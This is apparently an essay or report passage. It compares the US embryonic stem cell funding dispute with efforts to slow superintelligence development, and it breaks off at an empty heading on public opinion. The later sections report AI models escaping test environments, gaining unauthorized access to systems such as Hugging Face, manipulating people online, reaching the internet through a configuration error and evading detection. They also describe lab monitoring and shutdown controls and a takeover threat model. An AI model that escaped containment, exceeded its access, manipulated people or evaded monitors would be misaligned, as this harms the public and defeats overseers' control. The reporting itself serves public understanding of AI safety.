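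## Stem cell research as a precedent

Human embryonic stem cells can become any tissue of the body, but scientists have to destroy an early human embryo to obtain them. Both sides of the inevitability debate can cite the American dispute over these cells. Determinists can point out that the research continued under a president who thought it wrong, while defenders of restraint can reply that it slowed for some years and that a scientist who disliked destroying embryos then found a way to avoid using them. The federal government limited what its own money could pay for but left others free to continue the research, so the policy was never a ban, though people often describe it as one.

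### Embryos and federal money

Opponents of embryonic stem cell research believe that an embryo is a human being at its earliest stage, so destroying one for its cells is wrong even if many patients might benefit. Snead and Kheriaty (2026), bioethicists who hold this view, argue that if the law protects people according to their mental ability or their value to society, nobody's rights are secure. Supporters answer that a five-day-old embryo is a ball of one or two hundred cells without a nervous system, and that fertility clinics discard many embryos anyway. In 2004 more than 200 members of Congress wrote to President George W. Bush that clinics had about 400,000 frozen embryos. Snead and Kheriaty reply that even an unwanted embryo is not raw material.

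The US government avoided paying for embryo research long before anyone had human embryonic stem cells. The Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*, a history written for Congress, explains why. Federal rules in the 1970s required an ethics board to review any research on IVF. The board found such research acceptable in 1979, but the department responsible dissolved the board the next year and never appointed another. Nobody could then get the required approval, and Congress did not remove the requirement until 1993. A congressional committee complained that this had left the field to private companies "without regulation or clear ethical or medical guidelines". Those companies' clinics produced the spare embryos that stem cell researchers later wanted.

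In 1994 an expert panel recommended federal funding for some embryo research, including work on stem cells. President Clinton immediately ruled out paying to create embryos for research. In January 1996 Congress went further with the Dickey Amendment, which forbids the health department to pay for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Congress has kept renewing it as part of the annual budget.

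### Geron's money and Wisconsin's patents

The ban on federal money did not prevent the discovery. In November 1998 James Thomson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin announced that they had isolated human embryonic stem cells. They took the inner cells from 14 embryos donated by fertility patients, grew them on a layer of mouse cells, and obtained five lines. A *line* is a population of cells that keeps dividing, so one embryo can supply laboratories for decades. Geron, a Californian biotechnology company, paid for this work and for a team at Johns Hopkins University that obtained similar cells from aborted fetuses.

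The foundation that manages Wisconsin's patents patented the method and the cells in the United States. Geron received exclusive commercial rights to several tissues that scientists might grow from the cells. In August 2001 the foundation sued Geron to stop it from claiming rights to more, and in the settlement Geron kept exclusive rights to nerve, heart and insulin-producing cells. University scientists could buy the cells for $5,000, and later for $500. Consumer groups challenged the patents in 2006, and the foundation eased its terms the next year.

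In 2008 the European Patent Office refused Wisconsin a patent on the invention because European law bars patents on inventions that require destroying human embryos. The rule was a moral one, but it prevented a monopoly, so companies could use the method freely in any European country that allowed the research. The American government, by contrast, had declined for moral reasons to fund the discovery and then granted a private body control over it.

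### President Bush's rule and California's answer

In January 1999 a government lawyer concluded that stem cells are not embryos, because they cannot develop into a person. Federal money could therefore pay for studying the cells as long as someone else had paid to derive them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, published guidelines in August 2000 and invited applications. President Bush took office before the NIH had awarded any grants, and his administration suspended the review of applications.

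On 9 August 2001 Bush announced a compromise. Federal money could pay for research on stem cell lines that already existed, "where the life and death decision has already been made", but not on any line derived later. The cut-off date was meant to let research benefit from a past wrong without encouraging a new one. If scientists knew that no new line would qualify, federal grants would give them no reason to destroy another embryo.

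The rule both provided the first federal money for this research and limited it. It did not restrict private, state or local money. The federal limit was tighter than it first looked, because only 21 of the 78 eligible lines NIH listed turned out to be available and usable. These were harder to work with than newer lines, and most had been in contact with mouse cells, which made it doubtful that they could be used to treat patients. A scientist who wanted to use newer lines had to build a separate laboratory with separate equipment, so that no federal money supported the work.

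California's response was the largest. In November 2004, 59 per cent of its voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years and wrote a right to do such research into the state constitution. This came to about $300 million a year, at a time when NIH was spending roughly $24 million a year on human embryonic stem cells. California's money, however, could also fund work on other stem cells. Opponents sued, and the state could not sell the bonds until 2007. New Jersey, Massachusetts, New York and several other states also offered money. Louisiana prohibited research on IVF embryos, but most states with restrictive laws had little of this research to lose.

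Congress twice voted to loosen the federal rule, and Bush vetoed both bills. President Barack Obama repealed the rule in March 2009. Opponents sued, arguing that research on the cells is inseparable from destroying the embryo, and in 2010 a judge halted the funding for 17 days. Higher courts sided with the government. The Dickey Amendment stayed in force throughout, so American scientists still cannot use federal money to make new lines, though they can use it to study them.

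### How much American research the rule prevented

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect through citations. They started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, which NIH had listed just before Bush's announcement, and counted how many papers cited them each year. They counted citing papers from America and abroad separately, based on the corresponding author's address. Scientists who build on a discovery nearly always cite it, so citations are a rough measure of follow-up work.

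They then did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered it in 1998 too, it was just as exciting to biologists, and no president had limited its funding. It therefore gives an idea of how stem cell research would have spread around the world without the rule. In simplified form, the comparison is

(American ÷ foreign papers citing the stem cell work) ÷ (American ÷ foreign papers citing the RNA interference work).

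The American share was similar in both fields before 2001, so the result was close to 1. Suppose that Americans later published 45 papers on stem cells for every 100 foreign ones, and 110 papers on RNA interference for every 100 foreign ones. The result would be 0.45 ÷ 1.10, or 0.41, which puts American stem cell research 59 per cent below expectation. These paper counts are invented, but Furman and colleagues did find a 59 per cent shortfall for 2002 and 2003.

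| Period | American stem cell research compared with expectation |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | No statistically detectable gap |

Overall, American work was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level, with most of the shortfall in 2001 to 2003. Scientists at the 25 leading universities lost less than others (about 33 per cent, against 46 per cent) and almost fully recovered after 2003. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001, but no effect was found after that.

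The 59 per cent fall is in American output relative to foreign output, so it does not mean that Americans published 59 per cent fewer papers than they otherwise would have. Part of it could come from foreigners publishing more, and some governments invested in the field because they saw America hesitate. A paper also usually takes six months to a year to appear, so a rule announced in August can hardly explain a fall of half in the same year. Furman and colleagues attribute that early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when nobody knew what the new president would allow. Wisconsin's patents may also have contributed. Furman and colleagues discount them because they did not change when the policy did, but the patent specifically on human cells was granted in March 2001, and only in the United States.

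Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) reached a different conclusion in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*. They searched a large database for papers on human embryonic stem cells, found 1,847 published between 1999 and 2010, and noted where the authors worked. They compared these papers with about 64,000 on other stem cells from the same years and nearly 14,000 on RNA interference.

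| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with constrained policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The American share of embryonic stem cell research was at least as large as in the other two fields, so Vakili and colleagues concluded that the rule had no significant overall effect on the amount of American research.

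Most of the difference between the studies comes from the years they emphasise. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers in the five years after Thomson's announcement, which is about 2 per cent of their total. If Americans had written none of those 42, the American share for the whole period would barely have changed. Furman and colleagues looked at each year separately and counted every paper that cited the early discoveries, so they had far more papers from those years. Their data end in 2007, just as the gap closed, while Vakili and colleagues' data include almost two years after the repeal.

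The choice of comparison also matters. Furman and colleagues thought other stem cell research was a poor comparison because many laboratories did both kinds and could switch between them. When they used it anyway, they found an American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. The two studies are therefore compatible, since American research fell sharply while the field was tiny and recovered as it grew. We can't learn from either study how the lost years affected patients.

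### Where the research went

Vakili and colleagues found that the rule changed where the research was done more than how much was done. Output grew at a similar pace in all American states until about 2007. It then rose steeply in states that had begun funding the research early and fell in states that never funded it. California ended up with 30 per cent of the country's papers and Massachusetts with 12 per cent. These states were already strong in biology, but the timing suggests that their funding made a difference.

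Nearly 30 per cent of American papers on embryonic stem cells had a foreign co-author. Americans worked with scientists in flexible countries, such as Britain and Israel, 3.9 times as often as with scientists in constrained countries. In the other two fields the ratio was only 1.5.

Opponents of the research might not care much about these findings, because they wanted to save embryos and neither study counted embryos. Vakili and colleagues report the closest evidence, from Moon and Cho (2014), which looked separately at papers on deriving new lines, the step that destroys embryos. American scientists did about 6 per cent worse in derivation than in the field as a whole. Countries with flexible rules had a share of derivation research almost 18 per cent higher than their share of the field overall between 2002 and 2005. So some of the destruction the rule was meant to discourage apparently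 moved abroad.

The number of embryos was probably small in any case. Thomson's team used 14 embryos to obtain five lines. At that rate, the 503 lines that NIH now lists would have required about 1,400 embryos. Clinics have hundreds of thousands in their freezers. People who regard each embryo as a human being will reasonably object that 1,400 is a large number.

The constrained countries, which included Germany, Italy, France and Japan, are better evidence of what the law can do. They produced 28 per cent of the papers on other stem cells but only 11 per cent of those on human embryonic stem cells. If their share had been 28 per cent there too, they would have published roughly 500 papers on human embryonic stem cells instead of 200. This effect was much larger and longer-lasting than that of the American funding rule.

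But Vakili and colleagues put each country in a single category for the whole period, although policies differed within categories and changed over time. Germany made it a crime to derive new lines but let scientists import lines derived before a cut-off date, which its parliament moved forward by more than five years in 2008. Countries also pass strict laws partly because their people, including some of their scientists, dislike the research, so the laws may not account for the whole effect. And the flexible countries had a larger share of this field than of the other fields, so at least part of the work was displaced.

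### A method that needs no embryo

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and colleagues at Kyoto University turned mouse skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells. They had picked 24 genes that seemed to keep embryonic cells in their flexible state, and used viruses to carry all 24 into skin cells. A few of the cells began to behave like embryonic cells. The team then left out one gene at a time to see which mattered, and found that four were enough. In November 2007 Yamanaka's group and Thomson's both announced that they had done the same with human cells. Scientists call these cells *induced pluripotent stem cells*, or iPS cells.

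Opponents of embryo research had been asking for an alternative, and one of them declared the debate over. Many scientists thought this was premature. The viruses used to make the new iPS cells could cause cancer, and nobody knew whether the cells were equivalent to embryonic stem cells. To find out, researchers had to compare the two.

Yamanaka had a moral motive. He told the New York Times in December 2007 that years earlier, at a friend's fertility clinic, he had looked at a human embryo through a microscope and was struck by how little it differed from his daughters. He thought "we can't keep destroying embryos for our research". But he said that some use of embryos was still unavoidable. He also had practical reasons. When he started his laboratory, bigger groups were already turning embryonic stem cells into tissues, and he has said that he tried the reverse partly because he could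 not compete with them. Cells made from a patient's own skin might also avoid rejection by the immune system.

This is a good example of a moral argument that changed what a scientist tried to do. The American funding rule had little to do with it, since Yamanaka worked in Japan with Japanese money. Bush ordered federal support for alternatives in June 2007, almost a year after the mouse experiment. The new method also depended on the research it was meant to replace. Scientists knew which genes to try, and how to keep the human cells alive, because they had studied embryonic stem cells for years. If every country had banned work on embryonic cells from all species in 1981, when biologists first isolated them from mice, iPS cells would probably have taken much longer to develop.

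Determinists can fit the episode into their theory. Bostrom's conjecture is about basic capabilities, and scientists gained the capability to grow any human tissue in a dish by two routes, despite the objection to embryo research. Opponents of that research have less reason to mind this, because they never objected to the tissue itself.

### The 14-day limit

A different restriction on embryo research lasted much longer. The American ethics board of 1979 proposed a limit of 14 days after fertilisation for growing human embryos in the laboratory. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. About a dozen countries now have such a law, and scientists elsewhere have generally followed the limit as a professional rule. At about 14 days, a faint line called the *primitive streak* appears and marks the future axis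 of the body. After that an embryo can no longer split into twins, so some philosophers argue that there is no single individual to protect before then. A limit set in days is also easy for anyone to check.

For more than thirty years, the 14-day limit did not constrain research, because scientists could not keep an embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Five years later the International Society for Stem Cell Research, the field's professional body, removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of forbidden experiments. It said regulators could consider such work case by case if the public supported it. In 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of 28 days, and Britain's fertility regulator backed the same figure the following year. Changing the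 British limit would take an act of Parliament.

The scientific case for extending the 14-day rule is that many miscarriages and birth defects begin in the third and fourth weeks, a period hardly anyone has been able to study. After about 28 days, scientists can learn from tissue donated after abortions. Opponents answer that a limit does not restrain research if it is extended as soon as researchers reach it, and that people who accepted embryo research because of the 14-day rule would have reason to feel cheated.

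Sceptics of moral argument would expect this order of events. But two leading teams did stop when they could have continued, and where the limit is law, scientists have had to persuade legislators as well as one another. Scientists have also begun to work around the limit. In 2023 a team in Israel used stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to build a structure resembling a 14-day-old embryo. There is now a dispute over whether the old limit should apply to such models, which shows that a rule written for one object can fail to cover another that is nearly the same.

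### The dispute in 2026

On 22 January 2026 NIH stopped funding research that uses tissue from elective abortions. Biologists use this tissue to study early development and to give laboratory mice a human immune system. Research using tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths remains eligible for funding, as UCSF's *NIH Fetal Tissue Change of Policy* explains, although the NIH announcement suggests a complete end to fetal tissue research. In October the War Department adopted the same rule for two years, according to an article on an anti-abortion news site, *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research* (Ertelt, 2026).

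NIH director Jay Bhattacharya officially justified the decision by saying that use of the tissue was falling and better alternatives had arrived. NIH funded only 77 projects using it in the 2024 financial year (NIH, 2026). Bhattacharya has also called the practice morally abhorrent, Ertelt reports. He told Mitchell (2026), in an interview in *The Real Reasons Why NIH Is Ending the Use of Aborted Baby*, that being personally "pro-life" was not a sufficient reason. He offered two reasons that people with other views could accept: public money should go to research that as many people as possible find ethically acceptable, and scientists were already moving to substitutes.

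The second principle is weaker than it looks, because the rule mainly affects projects for which the substitutes are not good enough. If they were good enough for every purpose, scientists would have switched without a rule. HealthDay's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (2026) reports scientists' warnings that nothing can fully replace fetal tissue yet. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *NIH ends fetal tissue research* called the decision "clearly a political decision, not a scientific one". The substitutes did make the decision politically easier, because cutting off a thousand projects would have been harder than cutting off 77.

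Bhattacharya also expects that a future director would find the policy hard to reverse, but the record suggests otherwise. The first Trump administration restricted the same research in 2019, the Biden administration lifted the restrictions in 2021, and a statement from the Department of Health and Human Services, *Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (2026), reversed the 2021 policy.

A day after the fetal tissue decision, NIH stopped reviewing new lines of human embryonic stem cells for federal funding and asked the public whether scientists still need such cells. Scientists can still use the 503 lines already on its list, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to diseases. Demand for new lines had fallen, and NIH last added to the list in December 2023. NIH (2026) also says that its support for embryonic stem cell research has been roughly flat since 2019, while its support for iPS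 cells keeps rising.

FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies, asked NIH to resume its reviews but also named areas where more investment could help develop alternatives. The International Society for Stem Cell Research warned that the pause could disrupt clinical research on neurological and metabolic diseases, according to BioNews' *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*. Comments closed on 24 April, and NIH appears to have announced no decision since, so the pause continues. Like Bush's rule, it freezes the list of eligible lines, but it is milder because the list is 24 times as long.

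Both kinds of cell have now reached patients. On 6 March 2026 Japan conditionally approved the world's first two iPS cell treatments, according to Jiji Press' *Japan OKs World's 1st iPS Cell Treatments* (2026). One is a sheet of heart muscle cells for heart disease, and the other is nerve cells for Parkinson's disease. The companies can now sell them, but each had tested its treatment on fewer than ten patients. For full approval they must collect more evidence over the next seven years, from a target of 75 heart patients and 35 Parkinson's patients, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Japan OKs World's 1st iPS Cell-Based Products*.

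Treatments made from embryonic stem cells have taken longer to develop than their supporters hoped. Geron began the first trial, for spinal cord injuries, in 2010 and abandoned it a year later to save money. The first four patients suffered no serious harm, but they did not recover any movement or feeling. Snead and Kheriaty say that as of April 2026 no country had fully approved a treatment made from these cells. No country had fully approved one made from iPS cells either.

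Later trials with embryonic cells look much better. In 2025 researchers reported that 10 of 12 people with severe type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin a year after receiving cells grown from an embryonic line. A treatment for Parkinson's disease, made from one of the lines Thomson derived in 1998, has reached a large final-stage trial. If either treatment succeeds, opponents of embryo research will have to defend an objection that would visibly deny patients an effective treatment, which they have hardly had to do so far.

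### How far the precedent applies to AI

Determinists can fairly conclude that a limit on public money will not stop research that other people want to fund. A company paid for the original discovery, and donors, states and foreign governments kept the field going when the president would not. It is also fair for defenders of restraint to conclude that even this weak limit held American research back for about three years, that legal limits in other countries had a larger effect, and that a moral argument helped produce a better method.

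The United States never tried a ban, so the American case doesn't show whether one would have worked. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to make it a crime to clone human embryos even for research, but the Senate did not agree, and neither bill would have covered embryos left over from IVF. The closest evidence is the constrained countries' 11 per cent share, which suggests that a law can greatly reduce research in a country, and that scientists elsewhere will do some of it instead.

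Whether that is good enough depends on the harm. Suppose that a country does a third of the world's research in some field, that a new law halves its work, and that four fifths of the lost work moves abroad. The world total then falls by

1/3 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/30,

or about 3 per cent. For someone who objects to destroying embryos, 3 per cent fewer is a real gain, and the country has also stopped taking part in what that person considers a wrong. An embryo destroyed in Singapore does not endanger anyone in Ohio. An uncontrollable superintelligence built in Singapore would, so a limit that merely moves the research achieves very little, except perhaps some delay.

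Opponents of embryo research also objected to the means, not the product. Hardly anyone minded healthy heart cells, so a new source of them could satisfy almost everybody. People who fear superintelligence object to the product itself, so another way of making it would not satisfy them. The closest equivalent to iPS cells would be narrower AI that delivers new medicines and greater wealth without becoming able to take over. Some companies might accept that, but a company that wants to replace all human workers would not, because narrower AI would not let it do so. A better parallel to the stem cell dispute is the complaint that AI developers train their models on books without permission, because developers could resolve it by paying the writers.

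The funding rule also did the most damage at universities that relied on federal grants. The leading AI companies do not rely on them, so limits on public funding would probably be less effective for AI than they were for stem cell research.

In another way, the stem cell precedent makes restraint look too weak. A stem cell laboratory needs a few donated embryos, incubators and skilled staff, which hundreds of institutions around the world can provide. Nobody could have shut down the field by controlling a single supplier, as governments might with advanced AI chips.

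American policy on embryos and fetal tissue has also reversed with nearly every change of party in the White House since 2001. Opponents of the research can partly accept this, because each restrictive period may save some embryos even if the next president lifts the limits. Limits on AI that lapsed every four or eight years would delay a superintelligence, but a single lapse might be long enough for someone to build it.

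## What warnings about superintelligence have changed so far

Since 2023, prominent AI researchers have repeatedly asked companies and governments to slow or stop the development of superintelligence. What happened after each request is only a rough test of whether argument can restrain AI, because nobody knows how AI would have developed without the warnings, and because the later warnings coincided with accidents, an election campaign and protests against data centres.

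### The pause letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the laboratories refused. Bengio was one of more than 1,000 experts who signed, according to Fortune (2023), and the total later passed 30,000.

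No laboratory paused. Google kept developing Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, founded his own AI company that month. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter, which he complained lacked technical detail. The proposed pause depended on every laboratory agreeing at once, and unlike most of the biologists who halted their experiments in 1974, the laboratories had products to sell.

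Governments responded more than companies did. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Seven companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House in July. In October President Joe Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, and in November Britain held the first international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test models. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. By then the warnings had led to a good deal of government research into AI's dangers, but no limit on training.

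### Two calls for a ban in 2025

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals, and that this can leave it with aims nobody intended. They say a superintelligence with such aims would have a use for energy and materials that humans need, and would be able to take them. People could not learn from the first failure, because it would kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that bans developing superintelligence and requires monitoring of all large groups of advanced chips. Peter Barnett, at the same institute, has worked out how long such a plan will remain possible.

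Critics reply that weaker systems will fail first, and that people can learn from those failures. Each side can cite the accidents of 2026, because AI models pursued aims their developers had not intended, but people could still switch them off.

The Future of Life Institute made a second appeal on 22 October 2025. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The prohibition would have no end date but would leave existing AI alone, so people would give up one product rather than a whole field. This narrow scope may be why people with so little else in common signed it, including Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 other people signed later.

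No government adopted the prohibition. Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* reports that early the next year Anthropic removed a core safety commitment, its 2023 promise not to train models for which it lacked adequate safeguards. If the length of tasks AI can manage doubled every 3.6 months throughout, it grew about twelvefold in the 13 months after the statement.

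### Escaped models and OpenAI's August pause

The first real interruption to AI in 2026 came from a government order rather than a moral appeal. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and the US government restricted it within days, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The restrictions ended on 30 June, by which time the government had also limited access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. A government can evidently restrict a model within a week, but these orders covered who could use finished models, not whether companies could train better ones.

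PBS reports that in July, about a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet. More than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies then signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included some of Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

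On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules.

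OpenAI also changed how it trains its models. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to halt the work for the most serious alerts. The company estimates this monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing the monitored models use. A company does not use that much extra computing merely for show, although it may do so to keep training.

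Accounts of the cause differ somewhat. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked the pause to the escape. According to Last Week in AI, OpenAI told reporters that its changes were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the breach had underlined their urgency. Since OpenAI's announcement names the incident first, the company seems unlikely to have paused when it did without the incident.

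Anthropic did not join in. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that it had said four days earlier that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI's slowdown was short. On 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause, it released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed".

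### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His main fear was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his prediction that such systems would soon "acquire real power and resources".

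The post had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Coxon had just given up his stake in the company by leaving two months before he would have received any of his shares. His warning therefore can't be explained by critics' frequent claim that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful.

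Others had made much the same argument to far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. Hinton, who was far better known than Coxon, left Google in 2023 to speak freely and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent.

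So the quality of the argument can't explain the difference. Lichtenberg mainly credits growing public anger about data centres, which had made people readier to think badly of AI companies. He also considers an *availability cascade*, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a belief that seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 115 million views are no evidence that Coxon is right. But the July escapes were evidence that companies at least had trouble containing their models, and Hinton had no comparable evidence in 2023. Coxon also had unusual support from an insider, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI behave as intended. Hubinger publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and personally estimated the chance at above 10 per cent within a decade.

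Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

Altman told OpenAI staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, attributes this shift to viral warnings, resignations and the security disclosures. Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause would have hurt OpenAI less than usual, because it could have used the computing power freed from training to serve customers.

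### Bengio's appeal to the people who build AI

Bengio made the argument to the United Nations Security Council in September. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* relies mostly on the summer's incidents, in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection. Altman and Amodei gave very similar speeches. The United States and China also began a dialogue on AI that month, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, but it has not produced an agreement to limit training.

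On 8 October Bengio published an open letter to researchers at the leading companies, many of whom had trained with him or on his work. He admits that he played down the danger for years because he loved the research (Bengio, 2026). He asks those who put safety first to leave the companies, arguing that safety work there is not slowing the race enough. Altman had said at the Security Council, "We have a choice in front of us." Bengio agrees, but thinks the chief executives have not acted as if they believe it.

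He also quotes Coxon, who told *Time* that many former colleagues accepted that the race would happen whatever they did, and tried only to make their own part of it as safe as possible. If this is accurate, belief in inevitability is helping to keep the laboratories staffed, as one would expect from Chandler's argument about determinism.

No mass departure had followed by early December. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, went to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition makes every company spend too little on safety. People who leave this way may do more good outside, but the companies lose some of the staff most likely to object.

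Bengio's appeals have been more successful at raising money. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany have given CAN$300 million (more than US$200 million) to his nonprofit LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. The grant is large for a research institute, but only slightly more than Anthropic spent per day in the third quarter. Five days after the letter, Bengio and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international regulator, which does not yet exist, and for public reporting of AI breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

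### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September OpenAI paused again, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. One of its research models had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause began 12 days after Coxon's resignation, but OpenAI gave the incident as its reason.

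During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on avoiding unauthorized behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI clearly gave up something it could have sold, but its restraint was brief, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

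Training resumed under stricter conditions, and OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access. If its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and a central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. The company also wants developers to write an evidence-based argument for safety before they continue any such training run, though OpenAI still decides for itself whether the argument is good enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* compares these documents to the ones used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls that standard an aspiration.

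### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. It contained four commitments and no dates. The dates came on 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
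|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is complying |

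The commitments are voluntary, and a company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, because the audit itself has no completion deadline. None of the five items limits what a company may train. Auditors could still matter later, since a government that decides to impose a limit will need people who already know how to check compliance. The companies made similar voluntary promises to Biden in 2023, including testing, but agreed to a date for hiring an auditor only after more than three years and the escape of several models.

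### State laws and a lawsuit

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe and made them liable if they didn't. Nearly all of the American technology industry opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that relies mainly on disclosure.

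| State | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

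Unlike the White House accord, these laws bind companies that would rather not comply. They have already had some effect. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a new framework to show how its practices matched California's law and the European Union's code. But a developer that publishes its framework and reports its accidents on time may still train whatever it likes. The fines are also small for companies of this size. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

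On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported that month. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. It is too new to have slowed development. If it succeeds, those warnings will have become evidence that a judge can act on. But lawyers may now advise executives to stop talking about extinction.

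### Public opinion and the midterm elections

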